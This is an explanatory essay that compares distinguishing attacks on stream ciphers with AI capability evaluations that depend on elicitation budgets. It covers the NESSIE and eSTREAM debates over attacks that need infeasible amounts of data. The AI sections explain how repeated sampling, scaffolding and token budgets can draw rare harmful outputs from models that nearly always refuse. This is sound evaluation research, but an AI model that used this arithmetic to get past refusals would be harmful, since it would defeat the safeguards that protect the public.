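# Does a Weakness Count if Exploiting It Is Infeasible? Stream-Cipher Distinguishers and High-Budget AI Evaluations

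## Distinguishing attacks and capability elicitation

Cryptographers and AI evaluators both try to find weaknesses before adversaries do, and both sometimes find one that no one could feasibly exploit. A cryptanalyst, someone who studies ciphers to break them, may prove that a cipher's output differs from random output, but so slightly that detecting the difference takes more data than any user will ever encrypt. An evaluator may get a language model to do something dangerous, but only after making thousands of attempts or spending a great deal of money. In the 2000s, cryptographers argued over whether such findings count as failures during NESSIE and eSTREAM, two European projects that assessed new ciphers. AI evaluators are now having the same argument as their budgets for testing a single model grow.

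### Stream ciphers and keystream

A stream cipher encrypts a message in small pieces, usually bits or bytes. The sender and receiver share a secret key, typically 128 or 256 bits long. The cipher expands this key and a public initialisation vector (IV), which changes with each message, into a long sequence of pseudo-random bits called the keystream. The sender combines the keystream with the message by exclusive-or (XOR), which flips each message bit where the keystream bit is 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The receiver generates the same keystream and XORs it with the encrypted message, which reverses the flips and recovers the original.

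Bjørstad explains in *An Introduction to New Stream Cipher Designs* that a modern specification also limits how many keystream bits one key and IV may produce, and how many IVs a user may combine with one key before replacing the key. The eSTREAM candidate LEX, for example, allows 2^32 IVs per key and 2^9 output blocks per IV, so a user who follows these limits produces at most 2^41 blocks (about two trillion) under one key.

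A stream cipher imitates the one-time pad, in which the key is truly random, as long as the message, and never reused. Even unlimited computing power can't break a one-time pad, because every possible message fits the ciphertext equally well. Generating and distributing that much random key is impractical, so a stream cipher uses a keystream that only looks random, and its security depends on how closely the keystream resembles random data.

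Cryptographers therefore test directly whether a stream cipher's output looks random. Englund (2007), in *Some Results on Distinguishing Attacks on Stream Ciphers*, describes a distinguisher as a black box that takes a sequence of symbols and returns either "cipher" or "random". Its quality is its advantage, 1 − 2e, where e is the probability of a wrong answer. The advantage is 0 for a box that guesses and 1 for a box that never errs. Bernstein (2008), in *Which eSTREAM ciphers have been broken?*, defends the standard definition, under which a cipher is insecure if anyone can distinguish its output under a random key from a uniformly random string.

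A distinguisher need not reveal the key or the message, and Englund puts it at the bottom of a ranking of attacks that has key recovery at the top, but it can still leak information. In Englund's example, Alice votes in a referendum by sending one of two large pictures, encrypted. Eve intercepts the ciphertext, guesses which picture Alice sent, and XORs that picture with the ciphertext. If she guessed right, the result is pure keystream. If she guessed wrong, the result is keystream XORed with the difference between the two pictures, and it looks random. Eve can use a working distinguisher to determine which result she has, and therefore how Alice voted.

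### Why every cipher has a distinguisher

An opponent with unlimited time can distinguish the output of any stream cipher from random bits if the output is longer than the key. For a given IV, a cipher with a 128-bit key can produce at most 2^128 different keystreams, but there are 2^256 possible strings of 256 bits. The opponent can use brute-force key search, running the cipher under every possible key and checking whether any keystream matches the string. This is a nearly perfect distinguisher because cipher output always matches, while a random 256-bit string matches with probability at most 2^-128.

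So the existence of a distinguisher does not by itself make a cipher bad. Bernstein points out that words such as "distinguishable" and "secure" carry an unstated limit on the attacker's computation. As a baseline for judging attacks, he uses a machine with P key-searching circuits. If each circuit runs for the time of T key tests against U target keys of K bits, the machine succeeds with probability about PTU/2^K. Even a billion circuits, each testing a billion keys a second for a year, would have only about a one in eleven trillion chance of finding a single 128-bit key. An attack is of interest only if it does better than this baseline with the same resources, and Bernstein remarks that a surprising number of published attacks do not.

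An attack can beat brute force and still be far from feasible. SOSEMANUK, another eSTREAM candidate, accepts keys of up to 256 bits, and cryptanalysts found an attack on it that takes 2^226 simple operations. That is a billion times faster than searching all 256-bit keys but, in Bernstein's words, "still far beyond any computation that will ever be carried out". Cryptographers call an attack an academic break if it beats the security a cipher claims but is beyond any attacker's means, and a practical break if a real attacker could carry it out against the cipher as it is actually used.

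### From a bias to the data it takes

Most distinguishers are much subtler than key search. They exploit a bias, the amount by which the probability of some output pattern differs from its value under true randomness. The size of the bias determines the attack's data complexity, which is the amount of output it needs.

Let an event happen with probability p in random data and p(1+q) in cipher output, so that q is the relative size of the bias. In t samples of random data the event turns up about tp times, but the count varies from one batch to the next, with a standard deviation of about √(tp) when p is small. In t samples of cipher output it turns up about tpq times more often. The excess begins to stand out when it is as large as the ordinary variation, that is, when tpq ≥ √(tp). Squaring both sides and rearranging gives

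t ≥ 1/(pq²).

Mantin and Shamir prove this rule in *A Practical Attack on Broadcast RC4*, presented in 2001. Halving the bias quadruples the data needed. The rule gives only an order of magnitude, because a test with a gap of one standard deviation is still wrong about three times in ten. For small biases, Englund multiplies the rule's estimate by about 11 to bring the error rate down to 5%.

Mantin and Shamir applied the rule to RC4, at the time the most widely used stream cipher in software. RC4 keeps a shuffled table of the 256 possible byte values and two position counters that start at zero. At each step it moves the counters, swaps two table entries and outputs a third. If the shuffled table holds a 0 at position 2 and does not hold a 2 at position 1, the first two swaps always move that 0 to the position from which the cipher reads its second output byte. About one key in 256 produces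 such a table, and for those keys the second byte is always 0. For the remaining keys it is 0 about one time in 256, as it would be in random output. Over all keys, the second byte is therefore 0 with probability of roughly 2/256, or 1/128, which is twice the frequency in random output.

Here p is 1/256 and q is 1, so the rule gives about 256 samples, each the second byte of a stream under a fresh key. In experiments with 200 streams, Mantin and Shamir distinguished RC4 from random with a success rate just above 0.64. This modest rate is expected because 200 random streams contain on average fewer than one zero in that position, and 200 RC4 streams contain between one and two. A test that is right 95% of the time needs a few thousand streams, which is still a trivial amount.

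The best distinguisher before theirs, by Fluhrer and McGrew, needed 2^30.6 output bytes, or about 1.6 billion. It relied on patterns with p = 2^-24 and q = 2^-8. By the rule, detecting any one of these patterns takes 2^40 samples, about a trillion, but Fluhrer and McGrew reduced the total by pooling nearly 1,800 of them. The contrast with 256 samples shows how sharply the squared term raises the number of samples needed when the bias is small.

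Whether testers find a weakness also depends on where they look. RC4's owners had analysed the cipher for more than 13 years, and outsiders for more than six, without noticing the bias in its second output byte. Their statistical tests typically took one stream of billions of bytes and counted how often each value occurred. Each stream contained only one second byte, so the bias had almost no effect on the counts. Restarting the cipher under a few hundred keys and reading two bytes each time made the bias "almost unmissable", as Mantin and Shamir put it. The bias also matters in practice, because when a sender encrypts the same message under many keys, the most common second byte of the ciphertexts is probably the message's own second byte. Later work on RC4's biases led to practical attacks on protocols that used the cipher.

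### Elicitation and its budget

In a capability evaluation, testers give an AI model a set of tasks and record which ones it completes. When the concern is misuse, the tasks stand in for parts of a harmful project, such as getting through a simulated computer network. The developer may have promised additional safeguards once the model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold. The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the model to complete the tasks.

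The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the common elicitation techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers can write prompts that encourage the model to plan or split up the task, connect it to tools such as a command line or the internet, sample several answers and keep the best, wrap it in a scaffold (software that feeds its results back to it in a loop), or have several copies criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as multiplying the training compute by five to twenty. Unlike these techniques, fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, changes the model itself.

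The elicitation budget has more parts than the data complexity of an attack on a cipher. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and had to set each part separately. They capped the tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) at between 5 million and 100 million per run, depending on the benchmark, counting everything the model read, wrote and reasoned through. They made five independent runs per task. In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run. In one condition they told it after each answer whether the answer was correct, and in the other they told it only that the answer had been saved. Two evaluations with the same token cap can therefore give a model very different chances of success.

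Testers can also spend the same number of tokens in different ways. AISI's *More compute, more capability* separates serial spending, in which an agent has time to notice and fix its mistakes during one long run, from parallel spending, in which several shorter runs each start from scratch and only one needs to succeed. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for computer security, measures spending in money, adding the price of paid tool calls, such as web searches, to the price of the tokens. AISI has also plotted the cost per success on difficult security challenges against the budget allowed. The cost starts high because runs with a small budget almost never succeed, then falls, and then rises again as extra tokens only prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

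The usual way to report the result is a success curve, the share of tasks solved plotted against the budget spent.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The mathematics of parallel attempts is simple. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query as the probability that one sampled answer shows the behaviour in question. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can fail a hundred times and then succeed. Jones and colleagues found that many queries a model nearly always refuses have a small but nonzero elicitation probability.

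Call that probability p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For small p this is close to 1 − e^(−pk), which reaches 95% when pk is about 3. An evaluator therefore needs roughly 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour, which means 3,000 attempts if the model succeeds once in a thousand tries and 3 million if it succeeds once in a million. For the same reason, rare behaviours surface once a model has many users. If each of 3 million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, it will probably occur at least once. The formula also limits what an evaluator can conclude from a null result, an evaluation in which the behaviour never appeared.

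The formula applies to one task at a time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) tested it on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts and found that each one followed the predicted curve. The average success rate over a whole set usually rose far more slowly, because a few tasks with a very small p stay unsolved long after the rest are solved. The formula also doesn't cover a long serial run, where later steps build on earlier ones and the attempts are not independent.

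*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) observes that a model that gives every possible text some non-zero probability will, with enough samples, produce a correct answer to any problem. Unlimited sampling is in this way like a brute-force attack on a cipher. The important measure is how much a model can solve with a feasible number of samples, which varies greatly. Taking 10,000 samples per problem raised the share of a set of programming problems solved by Gemma-2B, a small model, from 0.02% to 7.1%, but the Pythia models solved none of the same problems with as many samples. The statement that a model "could" produce a dangerous answer is therefore almost uninformative without an estimate of how many samples that would take, just as the statement that a cipher has a distinguisher is almost uninformative without an estimate of the data and computation required.

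### Why a bias costs more than a success

As biases and success rates get smaller, the number of samples needed to detect a bias grows much faster than the number of attempts needed to see a success. If a byte value's frequency is off by a fraction q of one in a thousand, detecting the bias takes 256/q², or 256 million, samples. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, reliably seeing a success takes about 3,000 attempts. When both rates are a thousand times smaller, detecting the bias takes 256 trillion samples, while seeing a success takes about 3 million attempts.

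A distinguishing attack needs many samples because its signal also occurs by chance. Random data contain zeros too, so a single zero in RC4's second byte proves nothing, and the attacker has to collect enough of them for a slight surplus to rise above chance variation. A program that passes all its tests, or a secret string retrieved from a guarded machine, hardly ever turns up by accident, so the tester can stop after one. The number of samples needed to detect a bias therefore grows with the inverse square of its size, while the number of attempts needed to get a recognisable success grows only with the inverse of its probability. An evaluator who assumes, as a cryptographer would, that tiny effects are out of reach will tend to dismiss model behaviours that a patient attacker could obtain with a manageable number of attempts.

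This contrast is between searching for a success that can be recognized and detecting a small difference in rates, though, and each field does both. Each guess at a 128-bit key succeeds with probability 2^-128, but the attacker recognizes the right key on finding it, so the search takes around 2^128 guesses, not the square of that. When evaluators compare success rates, the number of attempts they need grows with the inverse square of the difference, so telling an 11% rate from a 10% one takes on the order of a thousand attempts.

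The 3/p estimate is also too low, possibly by a lot, for an attacker who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Brown and colleagues sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics word problems, for which no automatic checker of the reasoning exists. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. When a standard method had to pick the answer, either by majority vote or with a second model that scored the candidates, the largest improvement was only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

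### Four questions in one

People who ask whether a weakness "counts" when it takes a lot of resources to exploit may be asking any of four questions, and the answers can differ for the same weakness.

One question is whether the weakness is detectable at all. With brute force and unlimited sampling it always is, trivially, so the useful question is whether someone can detect it with less work than the generic method requires. For SOSEMANUK, the generic method takes a billion times as much work as the attack.

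Another question is whether anyone can exploit the weakness within permitted use. If LEX users keep to the limit of 2^41 blocks per key, an attack that needs more blocks under one key will not have enough data. Such a limit does not prevent exploitation of the RC4 bias, which requires only two bytes from each key. AI developers have looser equivalents, such as caps on how many queries an account may send, but these stop applying once a model's weights are public.

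The attacker's budget also matters. An attack can stay within every usage limit and still need more computation than the world has, while a budget that looks extravagant in a laboratory may be small for a criminal group or a state. Models solved some of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only when they could use up to 50 million tokens. Most evaluations allow far fewer, but tokens are sold publicly, so an attacker could buy more than an evaluation allows.

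The last is whether the answer will still hold in a few years. In 2008 eSTREAM accepted 80-bit keys for hardware ciphers, and Bernstein predicted that future cryptographers would think this "a silly historical mistake". For AI models the answer may change sooner because, as AISI notes, more people can afford high token budgets as the price per token falls.

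## The view that an attack needing impossible amounts of data is not a break

In *On the Applicability of Distinguishing Attacks Against Stream Ciphers* (2002), Greg Rose and Philip Hawkes argue that the existence of a distinguishing attack has no bearing on how secure a stream cipher is in practical use. They ask whether an attacker could ever collect the data the distinguisher needs, and what the attacker would learn by running it. They submitted the paper in September 2002 to the last workshop of NESSIE, the European project that was about to decide which ciphers to recommend. Rose and Hawkes, who worked for the American mobile-phone chip maker Qualcomm, were not neutral, because they had designed two of the ciphers whose recommendation depended on the question.

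### NESSIE and the rule it applied

NESSIE, short for New European Schemes for Signatures, Integrity and Encryption, was a three-year research project that began in January 2000, supported by the European Commission. Its partners, six universities and the company Siemens, invited cryptographers to submit designs, then attacked the designs and published the results. The partners hoped that standards bodies would adopt the winners, though no government had promised to. They received 39 algorithms, including six stream ciphers, and in February 2003 recommended a portfolio of 17.

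*Final report of European project number IST-1999-12324* (Preneel, Biryukov and colleagues, 2004) reprints the project's call for submissions. The call required any attack to be "at least as difficult as the generic attacks" on that type of algorithm, such as exhaustive key search. An attack easier than the designers had claimed would usually disqualify their entry. The security criteria did not mention distinguishing attacks, but the evaluators held them to the same standard, so a distinguisher faster than trying every key counted against a cipher, however much keystream it needed.

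Rose and Hawkes objected that this rule was unpublished. They argued that if NESSIE applied the rule evenly, it could not accept any of the symmetric ciphers (those in which sender and receiver share a key) it had received, because block ciphers used to produce keystream would fail too.

None of the six stream ciphers reached the portfolio.

| Cipher | When NESSIE dropped it | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
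| LEVIATHAN | After the first phase, 2001 | Repeated 64-bit output words are twice as likely as in random data |
| LILI-128 | After the first phase, 2001 | Attacks far faster than key search |
| BMGL | Final selection, 2003 | Too slow; internal state too small |
| SNOW | Final selection, 2003 | Distinguishing and state-recovery attacks faster than key search |
| SOBER-t16 | Final selection, 2003 | Distinguishing attack using 2^111 words of keystream; timing and power leaks |
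| SOBER-t32 | Final selection, 2003 | Distinguishing attack of complexity 2^153; timing and power leaks |

Rose and Hawkes designed the two SOBER ciphers. Ekdahl and Johansson, who designed SNOW, had published the first distinguishers against the SOBER ciphers in *Distinguishing attacks on SOBER-t16 and t32*. Rose and Hawkes had also published an attack on SNOW.

The Qualcomm team also sent NESSIE its objection in formal comments, which Preneel and colleagues answered. They conceded that the distinguishers give no method for determining the keystream of either SOBER cipher, but still considered a recommendation "inadvisable". They also objected to what the designers call stuttering, in which the ciphers discard some of their output at irregular intervals, because it affects running time and power use in ways that an attacker close to the device could measure. NESSIE therefore did not reject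 SOBER solely because of an infeasible distinguisher.

### Data needed and data available

Exhaustive key search needs only a few dozen bytes of known keystream. Nearly all the work is computation, and the attacker can always buy more machines to do it. The data for a distinguisher has to come from the victim, and spending more money doesn't make the victim encrypt more. The attacker must also know what the messages say, because an outsider recovers keystream by XORing a known message with its ciphertext.

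Rose and Hawkes conclude that the number of words a distinguisher needs should be compared with the number of words an attacker could obtain. NESSIE compared it with the number of possible keys, which is a different kind of quantity.

Their example is SNOW. Coppersmith, Halevi and Jutla had found a combination of bits inside the cipher with a bias of 2^-8.3, or about one part in 315. An attacker can't observe that combination directly because part of it is unknown. Adding six such combinations cancels the unknown part but multiplies their biases, leaving 2^-49.8. By the inverse-square rule, detecting a bias that small takes roughly 2^100 samples, which the attack gets from 2^95 words of keystream by combining the words in many different ways.

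To show how much data this is, Rose and Hawkes imagine a user encrypting films of about 2^40 bytes, or a terabyte, each. They put the total at 2^55 films. That figure is slightly too low, because a SNOW word has four bytes: 2^95 words are 2^97 bytes, which makes 2^57 films, or about 18 million for every person alive. Someone would have to encrypt them all under one key, and the attacker would need an exact copy of every one. At a terabyte a second, the encryption would take five billion years. (Preneel and colleagues give the requirement as 2^95 bits instead of words, which would bring it down to 2^52 films and make no practical difference.)

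Measuring a distinguisher against the key length also has the odd result that a cipher can pass because its key is shorter, even though a shorter key makes it easier to break. If SNOW had accepted only 80-bit keys (ignoring NESSIE's 128-bit minimum), trying every key would have taken 2^80 steps. The distinguisher needs 2^100, so it would not have beaten key search, and SNOW would have passed.

### Weak and powerful distinguishers

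Rose and Hawkes call a distinguisher powerful if it reveals something about the key, the cipher's internal state or its future output, and weak if it reveals none of these. A powerful distinguisher deserves attention because it gives the attacker a start on reading messages, while a weak one only allows the attacker to tell that a string came from a cipher. The attacker already had to know the messages to obtain that string, and usually knows that the sender was using a cipher, so they learn nothing new.

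They place the attacks on SNOW and SOBER in the weak class. In their comments to NESSIE, they added that many stream ciphers already in use have distinguishers of this sort, and their main example was a cipher that standards bodies recommend.

### The distinguisher in counter mode

A block cipher encrypts fixed-size blocks of b bits. Under any one key it is a permutation, so two different input blocks always give different output blocks. Counter mode turns a block cipher into a stream cipher by encrypting the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and using the results as keystream. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends this mode, and people commonly use it with AES, the American encryption standard, which has 128-bit blocks.

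Because the counter never takes the same value twice, no block of keystream ever repeats. Random blocks do repeat. Among n random blocks there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^-b, so the expected number of matches is about

n² / 2^(b+1).

With n = 2^(b/2) blocks, the expected number of matches is one half, and the chance of at least one is 39%. With twice as many blocks, the expected number is 2 and the chance is 86%. A distinguisher for counter mode therefore only has to collect somewhat more than 2^(b/2) blocks and look for a repeat. If it finds one, the data did not come from a block cipher; otherwise, they probably did. Cryptographers call 2^(b/2) the birthday bound, after the puzzle about how many people it takes before two share a birthday.

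For AES the bound is 2^64 blocks, or 2^68 bytes. It is the same for 128-, 192- and 256-bit keys, which illustrates Rose and Hawkes's claim that the amount of data a distinguisher needs is unrelated to key length. The bound is also far below 2^128, so AES in counter mode fails the test that NESSIE applied to SNOW. It fails by a wider margin than SNOW, whose distinguisher needs 2^97 bytes, about half a billion times as much data.

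The next question is what the attacker gains. After seeing n different blocks, an attacker knows that the next one will not be any of these, so it has 2^b − n possible values instead of 2^b. Measured as entropy (the number of bits of uncertainty), the loss is

b − log₂(2^b − n) ≈ 1.44 × n / 2^b.

After 2^64 blocks of AES, the attacker's uncertainty about the next 128-bit block has fallen by about 8 × 10^-20 of a bit, which is too little for anyone to use to read a message. These reductions add up to about 0.7 of a bit over the whole stream, so a test of the whole stream can succeed even though each block reveals almost nothing.

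Preneel and colleagues acknowledge the distinguisher and propose fixing it with blocks twice as long as the key. With 256-bit blocks and a 128-bit key, a repeat should appear only after about 2^128 blocks, and by then key search is just as fast. Such a cipher is an exception to Rose and Hawkes's claim that every symmetric cipher would fail, and the NESSIE portfolio did include a cipher with 256-bit blocks, SHACAL-2. But it also included AES and Camellia, with 128-bit blocks, and MISTY1, with 64-bit blocks. NESSIE recommended these as block ciphers even though each has a distinguisher that takes less work than key search in a mode that people were going to use.

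NESSIE's treatment of the two cases can still be defended. The distinguisher for counter mode would work against even a perfect block cipher, so it is generic in the sense of NESSIE's call and does not reveal a weakness in AES in particular. Leurent and Sibleyras (2018) also point out in *The Missing Difference Problem, and its Applications to Counter Mode Encryption* that a security proof rules out attacks on counter mode as long as the number of blocks stays well below 2^(b/2). A user therefore knows how much data is safe, provided the block cipher itself is sound. Nobody had such a proof for SNOW. The figure of 2^95 words was only the amount of data needed by the best attack found by 2002, which relied on a bias that SNOW's designers had not expected.

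### The experiment with imperfectly known messages

So far the attacker has known every message exactly. Rose and Hawkes tested how the counter-mode distinguisher performs when this knowledge is slightly wrong. They used 32-bit blocks, small enough for repeats to appear quickly, and generated 100 streams of 2^18 blocks each. By the formula above, a random stream of that length should contain 8 matching pairs, so 100 streams should contain 800.

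A stream cipher produced 778 matches. The expected count was 800, and it typically varies by about 28 either way, so 778 is ordinary for random data. A block cipher produced none, as it must. Rose and Hawkes then flipped one bit in each of the block cipher's output blocks, which has the same effect as guessing each 32-bit piece of the message with one bit wrong. The count rose to 822, which is also ordinary for random data, so the distinguisher no longer worked.

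Proponents of this view have a good point. Distinguishers that test for exact repeats need vast amounts of known message text with almost no errors. An attacker who knows only that a message is in English, or that it is a film, does not know every bit of it.

The result depends on the kind of error, though. If the attacker had the same bit wrong in every block, different blocks would remain different, and the count would have stayed at zero. Even with errors in random positions, the expected count is slightly lower than for random data. The flip lands on the same position in both blocks of one pair in 32, and those pairs still can't match, so the expected count is 775 instead of 800. Chance variation of 28 hides that gap of 25. By the rule for biases, the gap would begin to show once random data were expected to give about a thousand matches, only slightly more than in the experiment. The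 distinguisher therefore still works, but the attacker needs about a thousand matches where a single one was nearly enough before, and that takes roughly 32 times as many blocks from one stream.

### What depends on the messages being unpredictable

The comparison between data needed and data available does not depend on how well the attacker knows the messages. In the film example, the attacker knows every film perfectly, and the attack is still impossible because there aren't enough films. The argument from imperfect knowledge does not apply to standard headers, published files or anything else that an attacker can copy exactly.

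The weak class depends on them too, though less obviously. A weak distinguisher is useless to an attacker who knows the whole message and hard to run for one who knows none of it. It can help an attacker who has narrowed the message down to a few candidates, like Eve in Englund's example of the encrypted vote. Eve needs no information about the key, the state or future output, so a distinguisher that is weak by Rose and Hawkes's definition can still reveal a message. With SNOW this remains theoretical, because each candidate would have to be 2^97 bytes long.

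Preneel and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that the weak class, strictly defined, has any members. Distinguishing a keystream from random bits means knowing that some sequences are more likely than others, and they observe that this is already a kind of prediction. In counter mode, for example, the attacker learns that the next block won't repeat an earlier one. Rose and Hawkes can still fairly say that this amount of information is negligible.

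Later work showed that attackers can use even a negligible amount of information per block. *Impossible plaintext cryptanalysis and probable-plaintext collision attacks of 64-bit block cipher modes* (McGrew, 2012) analyses attacks that recover unknown message text from the common block-cipher modes when the amount of data approaches the birthday bound. In counter mode, the attack works by elimination. No two keystream blocks are the same, so each one the attacker knows rules out one possible value for a secret message block. When a sender encrypts the same secret many times next to text the attacker knows, the eliminations accumulate. Leurent and Sibleyras develop message-recovery attacks on counter mode further, under what they regard as realistic assumptions about the attacker.

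So Rose and Hawkes's best example of a harmless distinguisher turned out to rest on a property that can expose messages. The label "weak" described what cryptanalysts knew how to do with the property in 2002. The argument from data has held up much better, because these attacks still need an amount of data near the birthday bound, which for AES is hundreds of millions of terabytes.

For 64-bit blocks the bound is only 2^32 blocks, or 34 gigabytes, which a gigabit connection carries in under five minutes. McGrew notes that people sometimes do encrypt that much data with 64-bit ciphers. This supports Rose and Hawkes's central point. MISTY1 and AES can both have 128-bit keys, and in counter mode both have a distinguisher that beats key search, so both count as broken if we compare the attack with the key length. Comparing it with the data available separates them correctly, because a busy server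 could pass MISTY1's limit in an afternoon and no user will ever reach the limit for AES.

### What depends on the attack not improving

A weakness of the argument from data is that it treats the resources needed for the best known attack as a fixed property of the cipher. The proof for counter mode justifies this, at least for the amount of data, but nothing justified it for SNOW or SOBER.

The NESSIE project's record on SOBER-t32 shows how quickly the work needed for an attack can fall. The cipher's designers described an attack that recovers the internal state of a version without stuttering in 2^320 steps. This was no threat, because trying all 256-bit keys takes 2^256. De Cannière reduced the attack to 2^304 steps, and Babbage and Lano then reduced it to 2^244, which is faster than key search. The total reduction was a factor of 2^76 in about three years. Distinguishers also improved.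 Ekdahl and Johansson's attack on SOBER-t32 applied only to the version without stuttering, and Rose and Hawkes told NESSIE in their comments that stuttering was an essential part of the design. De Cannière, Lano, Preneel and Vandewalle then found a distinguisher for the full cipher.

All these attacks remained far out of reach, and the improvements in state recovery reduced computation, not data. But SNOW's margin looks less comfortable next to them. A large organisation could well encrypt a petabyte of data, and SNOW's distinguisher would work on that much keystream if its data requirement fell by a factor of 2^47. That would be an enormous advance, but nobody had proved it impossible.

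SNOW also shows that the gain from an attack can grow without the attack needing more data. Rose and Hawkes maintain that no known attack would extract anything useful from 2^95 words of SNOW output, but their own earlier work contradicts this. Hawkes and Rose (2003), in *Guess-and-Determine Attacks on SNOW*, present an attack that recovers the cipher's complete internal state, and with it all later keystream, from 2^95 words. Ekdahl and Johansson report that Hawkes and Rose had already described this attack in February 2002, seven months before the paper on distinguishers. The attack takes 2^224 steps, so it beats key search only for 256-bit keys and no one will ever run it. (Preneel and colleagues swap the two figures, giving 2^224 bits of data and 2^95 steps, which can't be right because reading that much data would itself take far more than 2^95 steps.) The claim about 2^95 words therefore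 holds only for an attacker with limited computing power, and the argument from data alone does not include that limit.

SNOW's designers, Ekdahl and Johansson, list the state-recovery attack among the original cipher's weaknesses in their paper on its successor, SNOW 2.0. A designer who can still change a cipher has good reason to count even an infeasible attack as a weakness, because the cipher is easy to repair before anyone has adopted it. The calculation is different for people who already have a cipher in their products, and most of Rose and Hawkes's argument is about them. Rose and Hawkes were confident enough in that argument to judge RC4 adequate in 2002. Bernstein rejected their position in his 2008 paper on the eSTREAM ciphers.

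Their comparison also needs a figure for the data available, but NESSIE's call did not ask designers to say how much keystream a user may take from one key, or even to specify a rekeying procedure. Only the SOBER ciphers came with such a procedure from the start, and the other teams added theirs later. Without a stated limit, Rose and Hawkes had to appeal to what is physically plausible. That is easy at 2^97 bytes, but it would not settle whether a distinguisher that needed 2^50 bytes is a break.

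## The view that any distinguisher within the stated limits is a break

Bernstein judges a case like the 2^50-byte distinguisher by the limits in the cipher's documentation. He counts the attack only if those limits let a user produce 2^50 bytes under one key. Within the limits, he considers any distinguisher a break, even if it reveals nothing about the key.

Bernstein set out this view while reviewing the candidates in eSTREAM, a European project started in 2004, partly because NESSIE had recommended no stream ciphers. eSTREAM collected 34 new stream ciphers and invited cryptographers to attack them. It ended in 2008 with a portfolio of eight promising designs, four for fast software with keys of at least 128 bits and four for small hardware with keys of at least 80 bits. Like Rose and Hawkes, Bernstein had a stake in the outcome, because he designed Salsa20, one of the eight.

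He notes that the definition of security usually makes no difference, because the designer accepts the attack and withdraws the cipher, and then hardly anyone uses it. The definition matters when a designer agrees that an attack works as described but denies that it is a break.

### The standard definition

Theoreticians say that a secure cipher is a pseudorandom function. In their test, an attacker queries a box that accepts nonces (numbers used only once, also called IVs) and returns a string for each. The box contains either the cipher, running under a random secret key, or a source of truly random strings, and the attacker has to say which. If the attacker answers "cipher" with probability a when the box contains the cipher and with probability b when it doesn't, the attacker's advantage is a − b, which equals Englund's 1 − 2e when the two cases are equally likely. A cipher is insecure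 if an attacker with realistic computing power can get a significant advantage.

This test favors the attacker. Bjørstad, who also requires that nobody can distinguish a cipher's output from random within its usage limits, assumes the attacker has large amounts of keystream under IVs the attacker chooses. A cipher that is secure under these conditions should also be secure under more realistic ones. But Bjørstad stresses that failing under them doesn't imply failing under realistic ones, because the attack may be only an academic break.

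### Why an attack need not find the key

Two of Bernstein's examples are attacks that do not recover the key. In one, Wu and Preneel showed that among 2^23 carefully chosen nonces for the cipher Py, about 2^7 produce the same keystream. If a sender encrypts two messages with the same keystream, anyone can XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel the keystream and get the XOR of the messages, which reveals a great deal of their content.

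The other example is Bernstein's hypothetical variant of Hermes8F, a cipher whose key can be recovered from a few bytes of output by a fast, known attack. The variant first passes the key through MD5, a function that is hard to reverse, and then runs Hermes8F on the result. The same attack now recovers the MD5 output instead of the key, but that is enough to generate the rest of the keystream. Bernstein thinks it would be foolish to call Hermes8F broken and the variant secure.

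Neither example counts against Rose and Hawkes's view, because both attacks let the attacker predict keystream, which makes them what Rose and Hawkes call powerful distinguishers. Their dispute with Bernstein is about distinguishers that don't let an attacker predict anything useful.

### The stockbroker

For these, Bernstein describes a user who sends a stockbroker one encrypted message a day. The message is "BUY SHARES TODAY" on special days and random garbage on all others, so that an observer can't learn anything from the mere existence of a message. The observer XORs each ciphertext with "BUY SHARES TODAY" and runs a distinguisher on the result, as Eve does with Alice's vote. The observer then knows when to buy, or at least has better odds than before.

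The size of the improvement depends on the bias. Suppose the user encrypts with RC4 under a fresh key each day, and one day in ten is special. RC4's second byte is 0 twice as often as a random byte. The observer finds a 0 in that position about once every eight months, and it raises the probability that the day is special from 10% to about 18%. If the relative bias were one in a billion, the same observation would raise the probability by less than one part in ten billion.

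Waiting longer doesn't help the observer much, because each message gives only a weak hint about what the user sent that day. The hints from two hundred messages combine into strong evidence only if they all bear on the same question, for example if the user sends either the order every day or garbage every day.

Bernstein says novices often dismiss distinguishers as merely "theoretical", a criticism he calls "fundamentally misplaced". Encryption is supposed to stop an observer from checking a guess about a message, and a distinguisher lets the observer do that for at least some kinds of message. A designer can't know what users will send, so can't rule out messages of that kind. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only key recovery does harm, but it doesn't show that the harm is large. For a bias as small as SNOW's, "theoretical" is a fair description of the harm's size.

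### Attacks that need more than the limit

Bernstein applies this strict standard only to output within the designers' stated usage limit. An attacker sees only the output that a user produces, so attacks that need more output than the limit allows "simply don't work". He tries to avoid small limits in his own designs because changing keys often is a nuisance for people who build protocols, though he considers the burden on users modest.

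Dragon is the easiest case. According to *Attacks*, Bernstein's running list of results on stream ciphers, Englund and Maximov described an attack on 256-bit Dragon that needs 2^155 words of keystream, and Cho and Pieprzyk later reduced this to 2^151.6. Dragon's designers replied that their documentation already advised users to generate at most 2^64 bits per key. Even if a word were a single bit, the better attack would need more than 2^87 times that amount. Under NESSIE's rule, this attack would have counted against Dragon, since 2^151.6 is far less than the 2^256 steps of a key search. Bernstein lists Dragon as unbroken. The eSTREAM committee agreed, writing in *The eSTREAM Portfolio* (Babbage, De Cannière and colleagues, 2008) that Dragon had resisted every attack with some margin to spare. They left it out of the portfolio because other finalists were faster.

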